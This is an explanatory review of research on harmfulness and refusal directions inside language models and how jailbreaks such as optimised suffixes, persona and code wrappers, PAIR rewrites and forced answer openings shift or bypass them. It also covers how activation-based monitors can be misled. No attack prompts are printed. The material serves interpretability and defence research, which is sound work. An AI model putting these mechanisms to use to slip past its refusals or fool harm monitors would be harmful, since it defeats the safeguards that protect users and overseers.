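# Harmful-content features in large language models and their robustness across adversarial prompts

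## What harmful-content features are and how they are read

A harmful-content feature is a quantity inside a large language model that takes different values on harmful and harmless requests. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that rewords such a request or surrounds it with other text so that the model answers anyway. Researchers who record a model's internal numbers can often tell harmful requests from harmless ones before the model has produced a word. This raises the questions of whether that difference remains when a jailbreak succeeds and, if it does, whether it does anything to make the model refuse. The answers depend a good deal on which numbers the researchers read, at which point in the prompt they read them, and what rule they use to interpret them.

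### From a prompt to a list of numbers

A language model first cuts a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of (typically) a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads carry information between positions: for each token, a head weighs the tokens up to that point and brings over a mixture of what their vectors hold. Its multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each position separately. Both parts add their output to the existing vector and overwrite nothing:

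new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared channel through which all the components exchange information. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can calculate any one head's contribution to it or subtract that contribution. The numbers in the stream at a given layer and token are the model's activations there.

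Each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its vector cannot contain information about later ones. A reading taken halfway through a request therefore misses the second half.

A chat model also receives more than the user's text. The text sits inside a chat template, a fixed frame of special markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends. Two natural places to read a prompt are the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the template, just before the answer begins. Both come after the complete request. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that only a few closing markers separate them.

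Zhao and colleagues gave three chat models plainly harmful instructions with and without those markers, and all three refused less often without them. Refusal rates fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2 7B, from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2 7B, and from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3 8B. The markers contain no information about the request, so much of the refusal may form only while the model processes them. Another possible explanation is that a prompt without its usual ending looks unlike anything in the safety training. In either case, activations at the two positions may hold different information, so a result from one position may not apply to the other.

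### Directions and projections

The simplest way to find a harmful-content feature is the difference of means. The researcher runs a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model, records the activation vector at one layer and one token position, averages each set, and subtracts:

v = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

The result is a direction in activation space. In *HARC*, for instance, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed their direction from 300 prompts of each kind.

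For example, if activations had only two numbers, two harmful prompts might give (4, 1) and (6, 3), and two harmless ones (1, −2) and (3, −2). The harmful mean is then (5, 2) and the harmless mean is (2, −2), so their difference is v = (3, 4). Dividing v by its length, 5, gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8). A prompt's projection onto this direction is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second.

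| Prompt | Activations | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (4, 1) | 3.2 |
| Harmful B | (6, 3) | 6.0 |
| Harmless A | (1, −2) | −1.0 |
| Harmless B | (3, −2) | 0.2 |

Suppose a new prompt has activations (4, 0). Its projection is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 0 = 2.4. The harmful prompts average 4.6 and the harmless ones −0.4, so the new prompt is slightly on the harmful side of the midpoint, 2.1. A threshold at the midpoint would flag it, but a threshold of 3 would not. A readout is the rule that turns activations into a harmfulness score, here a projection, and the threshold is chosen separately.

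The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, does not require a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. The four prompts in the table give an AUROC of 1, since both harmful ones outscore both harmless ones. Adding a harmless prompt that scores 3.5, such as a chemistry homework question with alarming vocabulary, makes six harmful–harmless pairs, of which the score orders five correctly, and the AUROC falls to 0.83. This is a harmful-intent AUROC. The same statistic can be computed for successful and failed attacks, which gives an outcome AUROC. A score can be excellent at detecting harmful intent but useless for predicting which attacks will succeed.

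### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on labelled activations. Like the difference of means, it computes a weighted sum. Training picks the weights that best separate the labelled examples, whereas the difference of means uses the direction from one average to the other. With thousands of dimensions available, a probe has a lot of freedom to find some direction that separates the examples. This freedom is useful, but it is also a reason to distrust the probe a little.

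A representation may contain information that a linear probe fails to find. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between whether a representation contains some information and whether a linear rule can extract it, and cites work in which a non-linear probe recovered sentence syntax more accurately than comparable linear probes.

Probes and mean differences both need someone to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite an activation vector h as a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero for any given input, and then to rebuild h from that list. In the notation of *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026):

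z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here σ is a simple non-linear function, the W and b terms are the autoencoder's learned parameters, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Each entry of z is one SAE feature. Researchers hope that the pressure towards zeros makes each feature represent one recognisable concept, so that they can find the features that activate on dangerous requests. The reconstruction is never exact, and studies that use only SAE features miss whatever it loses.

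### Changing the activations

So far everything has been observation. To learn whether a feature does anything, researchers change it and watch the output.

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. In the example above, adding v = (3, 4) to harmless prompt A moves it from (1, −2) to (4, 2) and raises its projection from −1.0 to 4.0. Ablation removes the feature. Harmful prompt B sits at (6, 3) with a projection of 6.0, and subtracting 6.0 times the unit direction leaves (2.4, −1.8), whose projection is zero. The part of the activations perpendicular to the direction does not change. With an SAE, the researcher instead subtracts the contribution of the chosen features.

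Modern work on refusal starts from an experiment of this kind. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 popular open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model they ran a small set of harmful and harmless instructions, took the difference of means in the residual stream after the instruction, among the template's closing tokens, and kept a single direction. When they erased that direction, the models stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones. (They also analysed what optimised attack suffixes do to the direction.)

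In 13 models, removing the direction reduced refusal of harmful instructions and adding it caused refusal of harmless ones, which is strong evidence that the direction controls refusal. It is less clear whether the direction represents harm. The model refuses most of the harmful instructions used to compute the direction and answers most of the harmless ones, so subtracting one group's activations from the other's captures both harmfulness and refusal. Zhao and colleagues note that later work often assumed the refusal direction encodes harmfulness, but they found a separate harmfulness direction at the last instruction token.

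Researchers have also questioned whether a single direction accounts for refusal. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction which steers refusal need not be the model's only representation of it, or a complete one. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that cones of directions can mediate refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals because the model lacks a capability, and finds a distinct direction for each. Yet steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing and refusing too often. The 2024 finding that one direction is enough to switch refusal on or off therefore still stands, but these results weaken the claim that the model represents refusal as a single direction.

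### Signals that a model carries and does not use

Arditi and colleagues intervened on the model, but many studies of harmful-content features only read its activations, and an accurate probe is weaker evidence than it seems. A probe is separate from the model, and it can succeed by detecting any regular difference between the harmful and harmless prompts, including vocabulary, topic or length. Even when it finds the right direction, the model's later layers may not use that direction. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats probes as detecting correlations rather than causes.

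In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed linguistic properties such as part of speech from the representations of BERT, an early language model, and measured how much worse its word predictions became. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much removing it worsened the predictions.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured this gap for individual features. They applied a truthfulness probe to Gemma 2 9B while the model judged factual statements under an instruction to answer deceptively. They ranked the model's SAE features by how closely each one lined up with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to it. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. Removing features that appeared on both lists flipped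 between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. However, the probe-only features affected the probe's own score about five times as much as the shared ones did.

The size of the gap calls for caution because it was considerably smaller on held-out data, where the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features 8.5%, and because the experiment tested truthfulness in one model, not harm. The order of the three groups did hold across five repetitions. The probe direction as a whole was already known to influence the model, but the features most closely aligned with it carried little of the effect. For harmful-content features, this suggests that a monitor can read a strong harmfulness score from a model whose answer does not depend on the part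 of the activations that produced the score.

### Jailbreaks and how researchers score them

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* divides jailbreaks into two types. Wrapper attacks leave the request intact and put other text around it. Rewriter attacks paraphrase or replace the request, often using another language model.

Whether an attack wraps or rewrites a request affects how activations can be interpreted. If a wrapper adds text after the request, the last instruction token belongs to the wrapper, and a score taken there reflects both the request and the wrapper. If a rewriter replaces the original words, a lower harmfulness score may mean either that the attack has hidden the harm from the readout or that the new prompt asks for something milder.

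Within these two types, studies usually group attacks into families. Optimised suffixes are strings of tokens that an algorithm finds using feedback from a model's internals or output probabilities. Persona attacks ask the model to play a character without restrictions, persuasion attacks support the request with arguments, and code obfuscation hides it inside a programming task. Multi-turn attacks approach the goal over several messages. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, uses a somewhat different set of seven types, which also includes small edits to spelling or word order and attacks on weak spots such as poorly covered languages.

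The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer when the attack is applied. A judge, often another language model, decides whether an answer is harmful. In Xu and colleagues' scheme, the judge sees the model's answer and the original request but not the jailbreak prompt, because the attack may have changed the request's wording beyond recognition.

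An attack can lower the refusal rate without raising the success rate by the same amount. Zhao and colleagues, for example, count refusals by searching the answer for stock apologies. A rambling reply with no apology and no dangerous content then counts as a non-refusal, though a judge would not score it as a successful attack. A drop in refusals is therefore at best an upper bound on how much harmful output an attack obtained.

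Even when successes are judged well, an attack's success rate leaves out a lot. Xu and colleagues warn that an attack with a high rate may not reproduce from one run to the next, and that two attacks with similar rates may exploit different weaknesses. For example, one might weaken the model's signal of harm, while the other leaves that signal unchanged and blocks the refusal.

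## What "robust" can mean for a feature and for a refusal

The usual definition of a robust feature comes from research on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier choose the wrong label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that many adversarial examples exist because classifiers rely on patterns that predict the label but that small changes can reverse. Their definitions can be applied to prompts, though with some difficulty.

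### Useful and robustly useful features

In their framework, a feature f is any function that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1. For prompts, +1 can stand for harmful and −1 for harmless. A feature is ρ-useful, for some positive number ρ, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over inputs. The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature has the right sign, so a useful feature is one that correlates with the label. A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some positive γ, if the correlation remains after an adversary changes every input in the most damaging way that the rules allow:

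E[min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

Δ(x) is the set of allowed changes to x. The adversary tries to lower f on a harmful prompt and raise it on a harmless one, and either change counts against the feature.

To test whether useful but non-robust features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary classifier would assign it a different label, and then gave the image that label. To a person, the training set looked mislabelled. A new classifier trained on it was still accurate on ordinary test images, so the small alterations must have contained patterns that also predict labels in normal images. A harmfulness probe that relies on vocabulary could be similarly fragile, because rewording a prompt easily removes those cues.

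Both definitions are averages, which can hide failures that matter for safety. Suppose three harmful prompts have worst-case scores of 3.0, 3.0 and −0.3. The average is still positive, at 1.9, although the adversary has pushed the third score below zero. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) uses a variant based on how often the sign of f matches the label. That frequency is more informative than the average for a filter that has to catch individual requests.

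### Replacing pixel changes with rewrites

For images, Δ(x) is usually easy to state: each pixel may change by at most 8/255, for example. For prompts, the natural replacement is R(x), the set of rewrites that ask for the same thing as x:

E[min over x′ in R(x) of y · f(x′)] ≥ γ

The formula has the same form, but nobody can list everything in R(x). It includes paraphrases, translations, fictional framings, wrappers of any length, and tricks no one has thought of yet. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that jailbreak research has no meaningful counterpart to the pixel limit, and that it is not always clear what should count as an attack. For example, asking a model to repeat harmful text already in the prompt produces harmful output but reveals little about the model's safeguards.

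They explain the missing limit by saying that harmful output is unacceptable whatever the prompt was, so an attack does not have to resemble the original request. This is true of refusals, but not of features. If someone rewrites a harmful request into a harmless one, a harmfulness score should fall, just as an image classifier should change its answer when someone replaces a cat with a dog. Testing a feature therefore requires judging whether each rewrite keeps the intent, whereas testing a refusal mainly requires judging the output.

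If the model's answer fulfils the original request, the rewritten prompt presumably kept enough of the original intent. This test only works for attacks that succeed, because a refusal or a vague reply does not show whether the rewrite weakened the request. A researcher who keeps only the successes has selected exactly the prompts on which the model's defences failed.

Finding the minimum is difficult too. An image classifier's gradients show how to change each pixel to increase the error, but gradients are a poor guide for text because it consists of discrete tokens. Rando and colleagues note that manual attacks still outperform automated ones at finding the worst inputs. A test with a limited set of rewrites can overestimate the worst-case score but not underestimate it, because an untried rewrite might score lower. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More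 Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that tests using automated attacks overestimate robustness, because these attacks typically fall well short of a 100% success rate even against undefended models.

### Six criteria and one example

Studies of harmful-content features rarely apply the 2019 formula directly. They use several other criteria, and a made-up example shows how much their results can differ.

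Suppose a readout has a threshold of 1.0. A harmful request scores 2.0 in its plain form, 1.6 in a persona wrapper, 1.1 in a code wrapper, and −0.3 with an optimised suffix. Plain harmless requests score about 0, but a harmless request in the same code wrapper scores 1.2.

| Criterion | Requirement | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The attacked harmful request scores above plain harmless requests | Passes for the persona (1.6) and code (1.1) wrappers, fails for the suffix (−0.3) |
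| Unchanged distribution | Harmful scores with and without the attack overlap by at least 0.5 | Passes for the persona wrapper (0.69), fails for the code wrapper (0.37) and the suffix (0.02) |
| Preserved ranking across attack families | Within each family, harmful requests outscore harmless ones | Fails for the code wrapper (1.1 against 1.2); the other families lack a harmless comparison |
| Stable threshold | Harmful requests stay above 1.0 and harmless ones below it | Fails for the code wrapper, where both are above it, and for the suffix |
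| Worst-case survival under adaptive attack | The lowest score that any allowed attack can produce is above 1.0 | Fails, because the suffix reaches −0.3 |
| Continued causal use | Changing the feature during the attack changes the model's answer | The scores cannot settle this |

The overlap coefficient in the table is the area that two distributions share. It ranges from 0 if they are separate to 1 if they are identical. A single request has no distribution, so the figures are calculated by assuming that scores for plain harmful requests form a bell curve around 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that each attack shifts the whole curve. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) uses this measure, and the "robust harmful features" in its title are internal signals of harm that persist when attacks succeed.

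Persistence is the easiest criterion to meet. The feature meets it in the code wrapper even though it loses almost half its strength there. Requiring an unchanged distribution is stricter, but odd for safety purposes, since a feature that became stronger under attack would fail. Neither criterion tests the feature on harmless requests inside the wrapper.

A feature can still rank harmful requests above harmless ones when its original threshold no longer separates them. If the code wrapper gave harmful requests a score of 0.6 and harmless ones 0.2, the ranking would be correct, but a threshold of 1.0 would miss every harmful request. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would fix this. No threshold can fix the scores in the earlier example, because any value low enough to catch the harmful request at 1.1 also catches the harmless one at 1.2. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues,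 2026) measures ranking, calibration and threshold transfer separately because each can fail while the others hold.

Worst-case survival is the closest of the six to the 2019 definition, and its result depends on how hard someone searched for prompts that lower the score. If the search misses the suffix, the lowest score in the example is 1.1 and the harmful request survives. An adaptive attack, whose designer knows the readout, is more likely to find the suffix that lowers the score to −0.3.

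Showing continued causal use requires changing the feature while the jailbreak is in place and checking whether the answer changes. The same experiment on plain prompts is not enough. For instance, Zhao and colleagues steered harmless instructions along their harmfulness direction, and models then tended to answer yes when asked whether the instruction could cause harm. This is good evidence that the models use the direction on ordinary prompts, but a jailbreak might stop them from using it without changing its value.

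### Harmless requests in the same wrapper

The code wrapper alone raises a harmless request from about 0 to 1.2, and a harmful request in the same wrapper scores 1.1. The harmful content adds nothing to the wrapper's effect, and a readout that detected only unusual formatting could produce the same numbers. If a researcher compares the wrapped harmful request only with plain harmless requests, the feature will still appear to have survived.

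The control is to put harmful and harmless requests into the same wrapper and compare the gap between their scores with the gap for plain prompts. In the example, the gap is 2.0 for plain prompts and −0.1 inside the code wrapper. Only the gap inside the wrapper can show whether the readout still distinguishes harm there. The 2019 definition already includes this control, because it lets the adversary raise the scores of harmless inputs as well as lower those of harmful ones. Studies that wrap only the harmful requests do not test whether the wrapper raises harmless scores.

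Luo and colleagues applied the control to a harmfulness score computed from attention heads. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and produced a plain and a wrapped version of each, using five families of wrapper. On Llama 3.1 8B, their estimates imply that wrapping lowered the average harmful score by about 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised the average harmless score by about 0.03. The score still separated the two groups, but the gap between their averages shrank from about 0.65 to 0.39, almost entirely because the harmful requests scored lower.

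The same study includes a case in which the control reverses the conclusion. When Luo and colleagues converted only the harmful prompts into simple text encodings, their score achieved a harmful-intent AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89, which looks like impressive robustness. However, a statistic that only measures how varied the characters in a prompt are, with no language model involved, achieved at least 0.997. Once they encoded the harmless prompts as well, their score fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, no better than guessing. It had been detecting the encoding. (It is possible that the model could not decode the text, in which case it had no harmful meaning to represent.)

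The control is easiest to apply to wrappers, because a harmless request fits into the same text. It is harder to apply to attacks that rewrite the request itself. A researcher can run the same rewriting procedure on harmless requests, but if the procedure searches for wording that avoids a refusal, it has nothing to search for when the model would have answered the original request. The harmless rewrites may then be milder or shorter than the harmful ones, which makes the comparison less reliable.

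### When the readout fails and the feature does not

A low score under attack has at least two explanations. The attack may have weakened the feature, or the readout may have relied on something else that the attack changed.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that a feature can count as useful and non-robust under Ilyas and colleagues' definitions even when the useful part of it is perfectly robust. Goh constructs such a feature by mixing a useful, robust feature with a useless one that is easy to disturb.

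The optimised suffix in the example could work by changing an internal quantity that does not help distinguish harmful from harmless requests. Suppose the readout adds two internal quantities. One marks harm and equals 2.0 for the harmful request. The other tracks writing style and averages 0 for both harmful and harmless requests. If the suffix moves the style quantity to −2.3 and leaves the harm quantity unchanged, the readout gives −0.3. A readout that used only the harm quantity would still give 2.0.

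Ilyas and colleagues accepted that their definition allows such mixtures, but replied that their experiments showed the image features they had found were not mixtures. If they had been, the classifier trained on the relabelled images would have associated the robust part with the wrong label and done badly on ordinary images. That argument concerns image data, whereas a difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts can easily include style or topic along with harm, so harmfulness directions could plausibly be mixtures.

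Luo and colleagues found direct evidence that the choice of readout matters when they fitted several to the same attention data. On prompts like those in the training data, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine had an AUROC of about 0.98, about the same as a classifier built from decision trees. On paraphrases, translations and other altered prompts, logistic regression averaged 0.55 and the support vector machine 0.64, while the tree classifier averaged 0.75. Someone who tried only logistic regression might have concluded that the information had almost disappeared.

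A single readout that works on attacked prompts, with the harmless control in place, shows that the activations still contain information about harm. A failed readout is much weaker evidence that the information is gone, because another readout might succeed. But a new probe trained on attacked prompts may work by finding a different pattern from the one that separated harmful from harmless plain prompts, so its success doesn't show that the original feature survived.

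### What counts as a robust refusal

A refusal is robust if, given a stated set of rewrites of a harmful request, the model withholds harmful output for every one. The researcher has to state the set because no test can cover all possible rewrites, and also has to say what counts as harmful output and who judges it.

*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes criteria for a successful attack that range from any answer that is not a refusal to an answer that is relevant, correct and complete enough to act on.

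The choice of judge can matter as much as the criterion, so a claim of robust refusal means little without a named judge. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) reports that changing the judging model while keeping the same judging prompt can substantially alter the attack success rate. In Luo and colleagues' results, an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt had a 94% success rate against Llama 3.1 8B when judged by Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, and 26% when judged by Qwen3, a general-purpose model. Llama Guard had guided several of their attack searches, which may explain part of the difference.

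A model that refuses everything would satisfy the definition. Rando and colleagues call such a model safe but useless. A practical standard therefore also requires the model to answer harmless requests, preferably including ones in the same wrappers.

Then there is chance. Language models usually choose each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities they have calculated, so a prompt that produces a refusal once may produce something else the next time. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, define the harmful reachability of a prompt x as the total probability of all continuations, up to a given length, that a judge labels harmful:

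H(x) = sum of p(continuation | x) over harmful continuations

There are too many possible continuations to check them all, so one method builds a tree of the most likely ones and adds up the probabilities of the harmful branches.

Harmful reachability was measured for four open-weight models on 100 harmful requests. When the models always chose the most likely next token, the attack success rate was 0% for all four. Harmful reachability was 0.002 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.004 for both Qwen2.5 models, and 0.211 for Mistral 7B. If those figures were the true chances of a harmful answer, ten attempts at the same prompt would produce at least one harmful answer about 2% of the time for Llama and about 91% of the time for Mistral.

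Low reachability on plain requests did not guarantee low reachability under attack. Kapoor and colleagues also put the requests into 18 known jailbreak templates and took the highest value from any template. This worst-case measure was about 0.91 for both Qwen models, 0.78 for Mistral and 0.14 for Llama. The Qwen models therefore looked somewhat less safe than Mistral under attack, although they had looked much safer on plain requests.

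These numbers are better for comparing models than for estimating absolute risk. The trees were only a few tokens deep, so the judge labelled just the openings of answers. To check the measure, Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 answers per model for each of 540 combinations of request and template, and had a separate classifier score them. The rank correlation between reachability and the actual rate of harmful answers ranged from 0.53 to 0.73 across models. This correlation is reasonable, but it doesn't justify reading 0.211 as a literal probability of harm.

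### How a model can detect harm and still comply

A simple example shows why a robust feature is not enough for a robust refusal. Suppose a language model refuses when h − t is greater than 0.5, where h is its harm signal and t is a competing signal, such as a tendency to follow instructions. For a plain harmful request, h is 2.0 and t is 0, so the model refuses.

Now suppose that a jailbreak leaves h at 1.6 and raises t to 1.5. The difference is 0.1, and the model answers. The harm signal is still well above its level on harmless requests, and a monitor with a threshold of 1.0 would flag the prompt. The attack did not need to weaken h, because even with h at 2.0 the difference would have been 0.5, which is not enough for a refusal.

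Some evidence suggests that something like this happens in real models. Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B diverge most in its late layers. Where the two are nearly perpendicular, an input can activate one without the other. The researchers suggest that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction whether or not the harm signal is present. In related work on images, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for adversarial examples that exploit blind spots in a particular model's weights without adding or removing features of the data.

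Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied an attack that forces the opening words of the model's answer without changing the prompt. The answer comes after the prompt, so the harm signal over the prompt is identical with and without the attack. But the attack reduced the share of harmful prompts that Qwen2.5 1.5B refused from 100% to 3%.

Other results from the same preprint suggest that the harm signal still had some influence. Under a weaker version of the attack, the model refused 41 of 70 prompts, and the harm score predicted which ones with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72. When Kwon added the harm direction back into the activations during the answer, the model refused 48% of harmful prompts, compared with 14% for random directions of the same size. Both findings fit the small model, in which h still counts but a large enough t outweighs it. They do not show that t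 is a dedicated signal, and a control on a model without safety training suggests that the attack mostly exploits a general tendency to continue a text the way it began.

Most of Kwon's experiments used models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. The effect was weaker in two larger models, where refusals fell from 98% to 24% at 7 billion parameters and from 100% to 15% at 14 billion. Forcing the start of an answer also doesn't rewrite the request, so the definition of robust refusal above doesn't cover it, and Xu and colleagues exclude it from the attacks they consider. The experiments still clearly show that a model can comply while its harm signal stays intact.

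What else would have to be true for a robust feature to produce a robust refusal? The model must use the feature in deciding whether to refuse, and must continue to do so under attack. No rewrite in the stated set may raise the competing signals enough to outweigh it. If h never falls below h_min and t never rises above t_max, the small model is certain to refuse when

h_min − t_max > 0.5

With h_min at 1.6, t must always stay below 1.1, which measuring h alone cannot establish. The feature must also respond to every kind of request that the judge considers harmful, since a strong signal on weapons requests does not make the model refuse fraud requests. The refusal must also last through the whole answer and across repeated samples.

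A robust refusal does not imply a robust harm feature. A model that refuses every prompt, or every prompt with a suspicious format, refuses robustly without needing a harm feature. Models can also refuse without internally representing the prompt as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that when models wrongly refused harmless instructions, their activations at the last instruction token mostly resembled those for harmless instructions they accepted.

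A narrower version of the converse is true. Suppose a model refuses every harmful rewrite in the set and reliably answers harmless requests in the same wrappers. The model computes its answers from its activations, so the activations must differ between the two groups in some way that holds across every rewrite. This difference could be a complicated non-linear pattern and might appear only as the answer begins, so it need not be the harmfulness direction that a researcher measured at the end of the user's instruction.

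## Comparing activations on plain and jailbroken prompts

Researchers have reported that when a jailbreak succeeds, the model's harm signal sometimes drops and sometimes stays high without producing a refusal. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found that the chat model Vicuna could still distinguish harmful from harmless instructions when the prompts contained jailbreaks, according to *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026). Zou and colleagues studied one model and two kinds of jailbreak. Ball and colleagues, who first posted their results in 2024, compared seven models and 26 kinds of jailbreak, and concluded that successful jailbreaks lower the signal in most of the models.

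### Evidence that attacks lower the harm signal

Ball and colleagues found a harmfulness direction by pairing harmful questions with harmless rewrites that kept most of the original words, then taking the difference between the two sets' mean activations at the last token of the instruction. The pairing makes the direction less likely to reflect only vocabulary or length. They then measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the activations on 352 harmful prompts, with and without jailbreaks, at roughly the middle layer of each model.

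On plain harmful prompts, the similarity rose quickly towards the end of the instruction and tended to decline during the answer. On successful jailbreaks, it was lower at the end of the instruction than on plain prompts. The difference was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. Ball and colleagues plot these differences on a scale that runs to 0.5 but give no table of values.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way, from 1 (the same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). Unlike a projection, it also depends on the parts of the activations that are perpendicular to the direction. With the unit direction (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example, activations of (3, 4) have a projection of 5 and a cosine of 1. If a wrapper adds (−4, 3), which is perpendicular to the direction, the activations become (−1, 7). The projection is still 5, but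 the cosine falls to 0.71. A long wrapper could therefore lower the cosine by adding unrelated content, without removing any of the harm signal. The lower cosine could still matter, because each layer rescales its input before using it, and the added content makes the harm signal smaller after rescaling.

Attacks that lowered the similarity more did not consistently succeed more often. The two attacks that lowered it most both mix the harmful request with innocuous writing tasks, and one of them succeeded on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B. A persona attack that barely lowered the similarity in Qwen1.5 14B succeeded about 96% of the time. Both writing-task attacks also end on a harmless task, so the last instruction token comes from that task, which could explain much of the drop in similarity. Harmless requests in the same wrappers would have helped to check this, but the study compared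 the attacks only with plain harmful prompts.

For each attack, Ball and colleagues also averaged the change that the jailbreak caused in the activations and called the result a jailbreak vector. These vectors pointed in similar directions across attacks, and in all models but MPT 7B they pointed partly away from the harmfulness direction. Subtracting one attack's vector made the models refuse prompts on which other attacks had succeeded. The researchers then removed the harmfulness direction from the jailbreak vectors and repeated the subtraction. The table gives the share of previously successful jailbreaks that still worked.

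| Model | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Same vector without the harmfulness direction | Random vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |

The vector lost most of its advantage over a random one in Vicuna 13B but almost none in MPT 7B, which fits the small fall in MPT 7B's harm signal. Ball and colleagues conclude that lowering the harm signal is a central mechanism in most of the models but not the only one.

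This is stronger evidence than a difference in activations, but it does not prove that the jailbreak worked by lowering the harm signal. Adding the harmfulness direction can make the model refuse even harmless questions, and subtracting a jailbreak vector that points partly away from harmfulness adds some of that direction. The model might therefore refuse because of that addition, even if the jailbreak worked some other way.

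### How far attacks move a prompt

Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, measured how far jailbreaks move a prompt's activations from those of harmful prompts towards those of harmless ones. They recorded activations at the last input token for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, reduced them to the two dimensions with the most variation, and drew a line from the harmful average to the harmless one. They then located failed and successful jailbreaks along this line.

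The attacks were GCG, which optimises a suffix; AutoDAN, which evolves a fluent prompt over many generations; and PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request. The percentages below show how far the average prompt had moved from the harmful average (0%) towards the harmless one (100%), and are calculated from the distances that Lin and colleagues report. In each pair, the first figure is for failed attacks and the second is for successful ones.

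| Model | Plain harmful request | GCG, failed / successful | AutoDAN, failed / successful | PAIR, failed / successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6% | 20% / 50% | 17% / 49% | 59% / 68% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1% | 17% / 53% | 35% / 51% | 55% / 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28% | 45% / 48% | 41% / 53% | 61% / 64% |
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 49% / 52% | 23% / 45% | 57% / 55% |

Successful prompts had moved further than failed ones in 11 of the 12 combinations of attack and model. The exception is PAIR on Gemma 7B, whose activations separated the harmful and harmless prompts poorly to begin with. But the distance associated with success depends on the attack. On Llama 2 7B, even failed PAIR prompts had moved further than successful GCG prompts. With PAIR, most of the movement comes from the rewriting, whether or not the attack works.

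Lin and colleagues tested whether this movement helps attacks succeed by changing the GCG search to look for prompts that move further along the line. The attack's success rate on Llama 2 13B rose from 26% to 62%, which suggests that the movement, or something closely tied to it, does help.

Like the refusal direction, the line may mix harmfulness with refusal, so movement along it could mean a weaker harm signal, a weaker refusal signal, or both. The same problem affects the results of *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which tested seven attacks on five models and found that jailbreaks shift activations towards those of safe prompts. This shift coincided with weaker activity in components that favour refusal and stronger activity in components that favour agreement.

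### What a suffix does to the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues compared activations with a direction that they knew could control refusal. They found one adversarial suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B, then ran 128 harmful instructions through the model unchanged, with that suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token of the prompt, the activations' cosine similarity with the refusal direction was high for the unchanged instructions and for those with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to nearly the level of harmless instructions.

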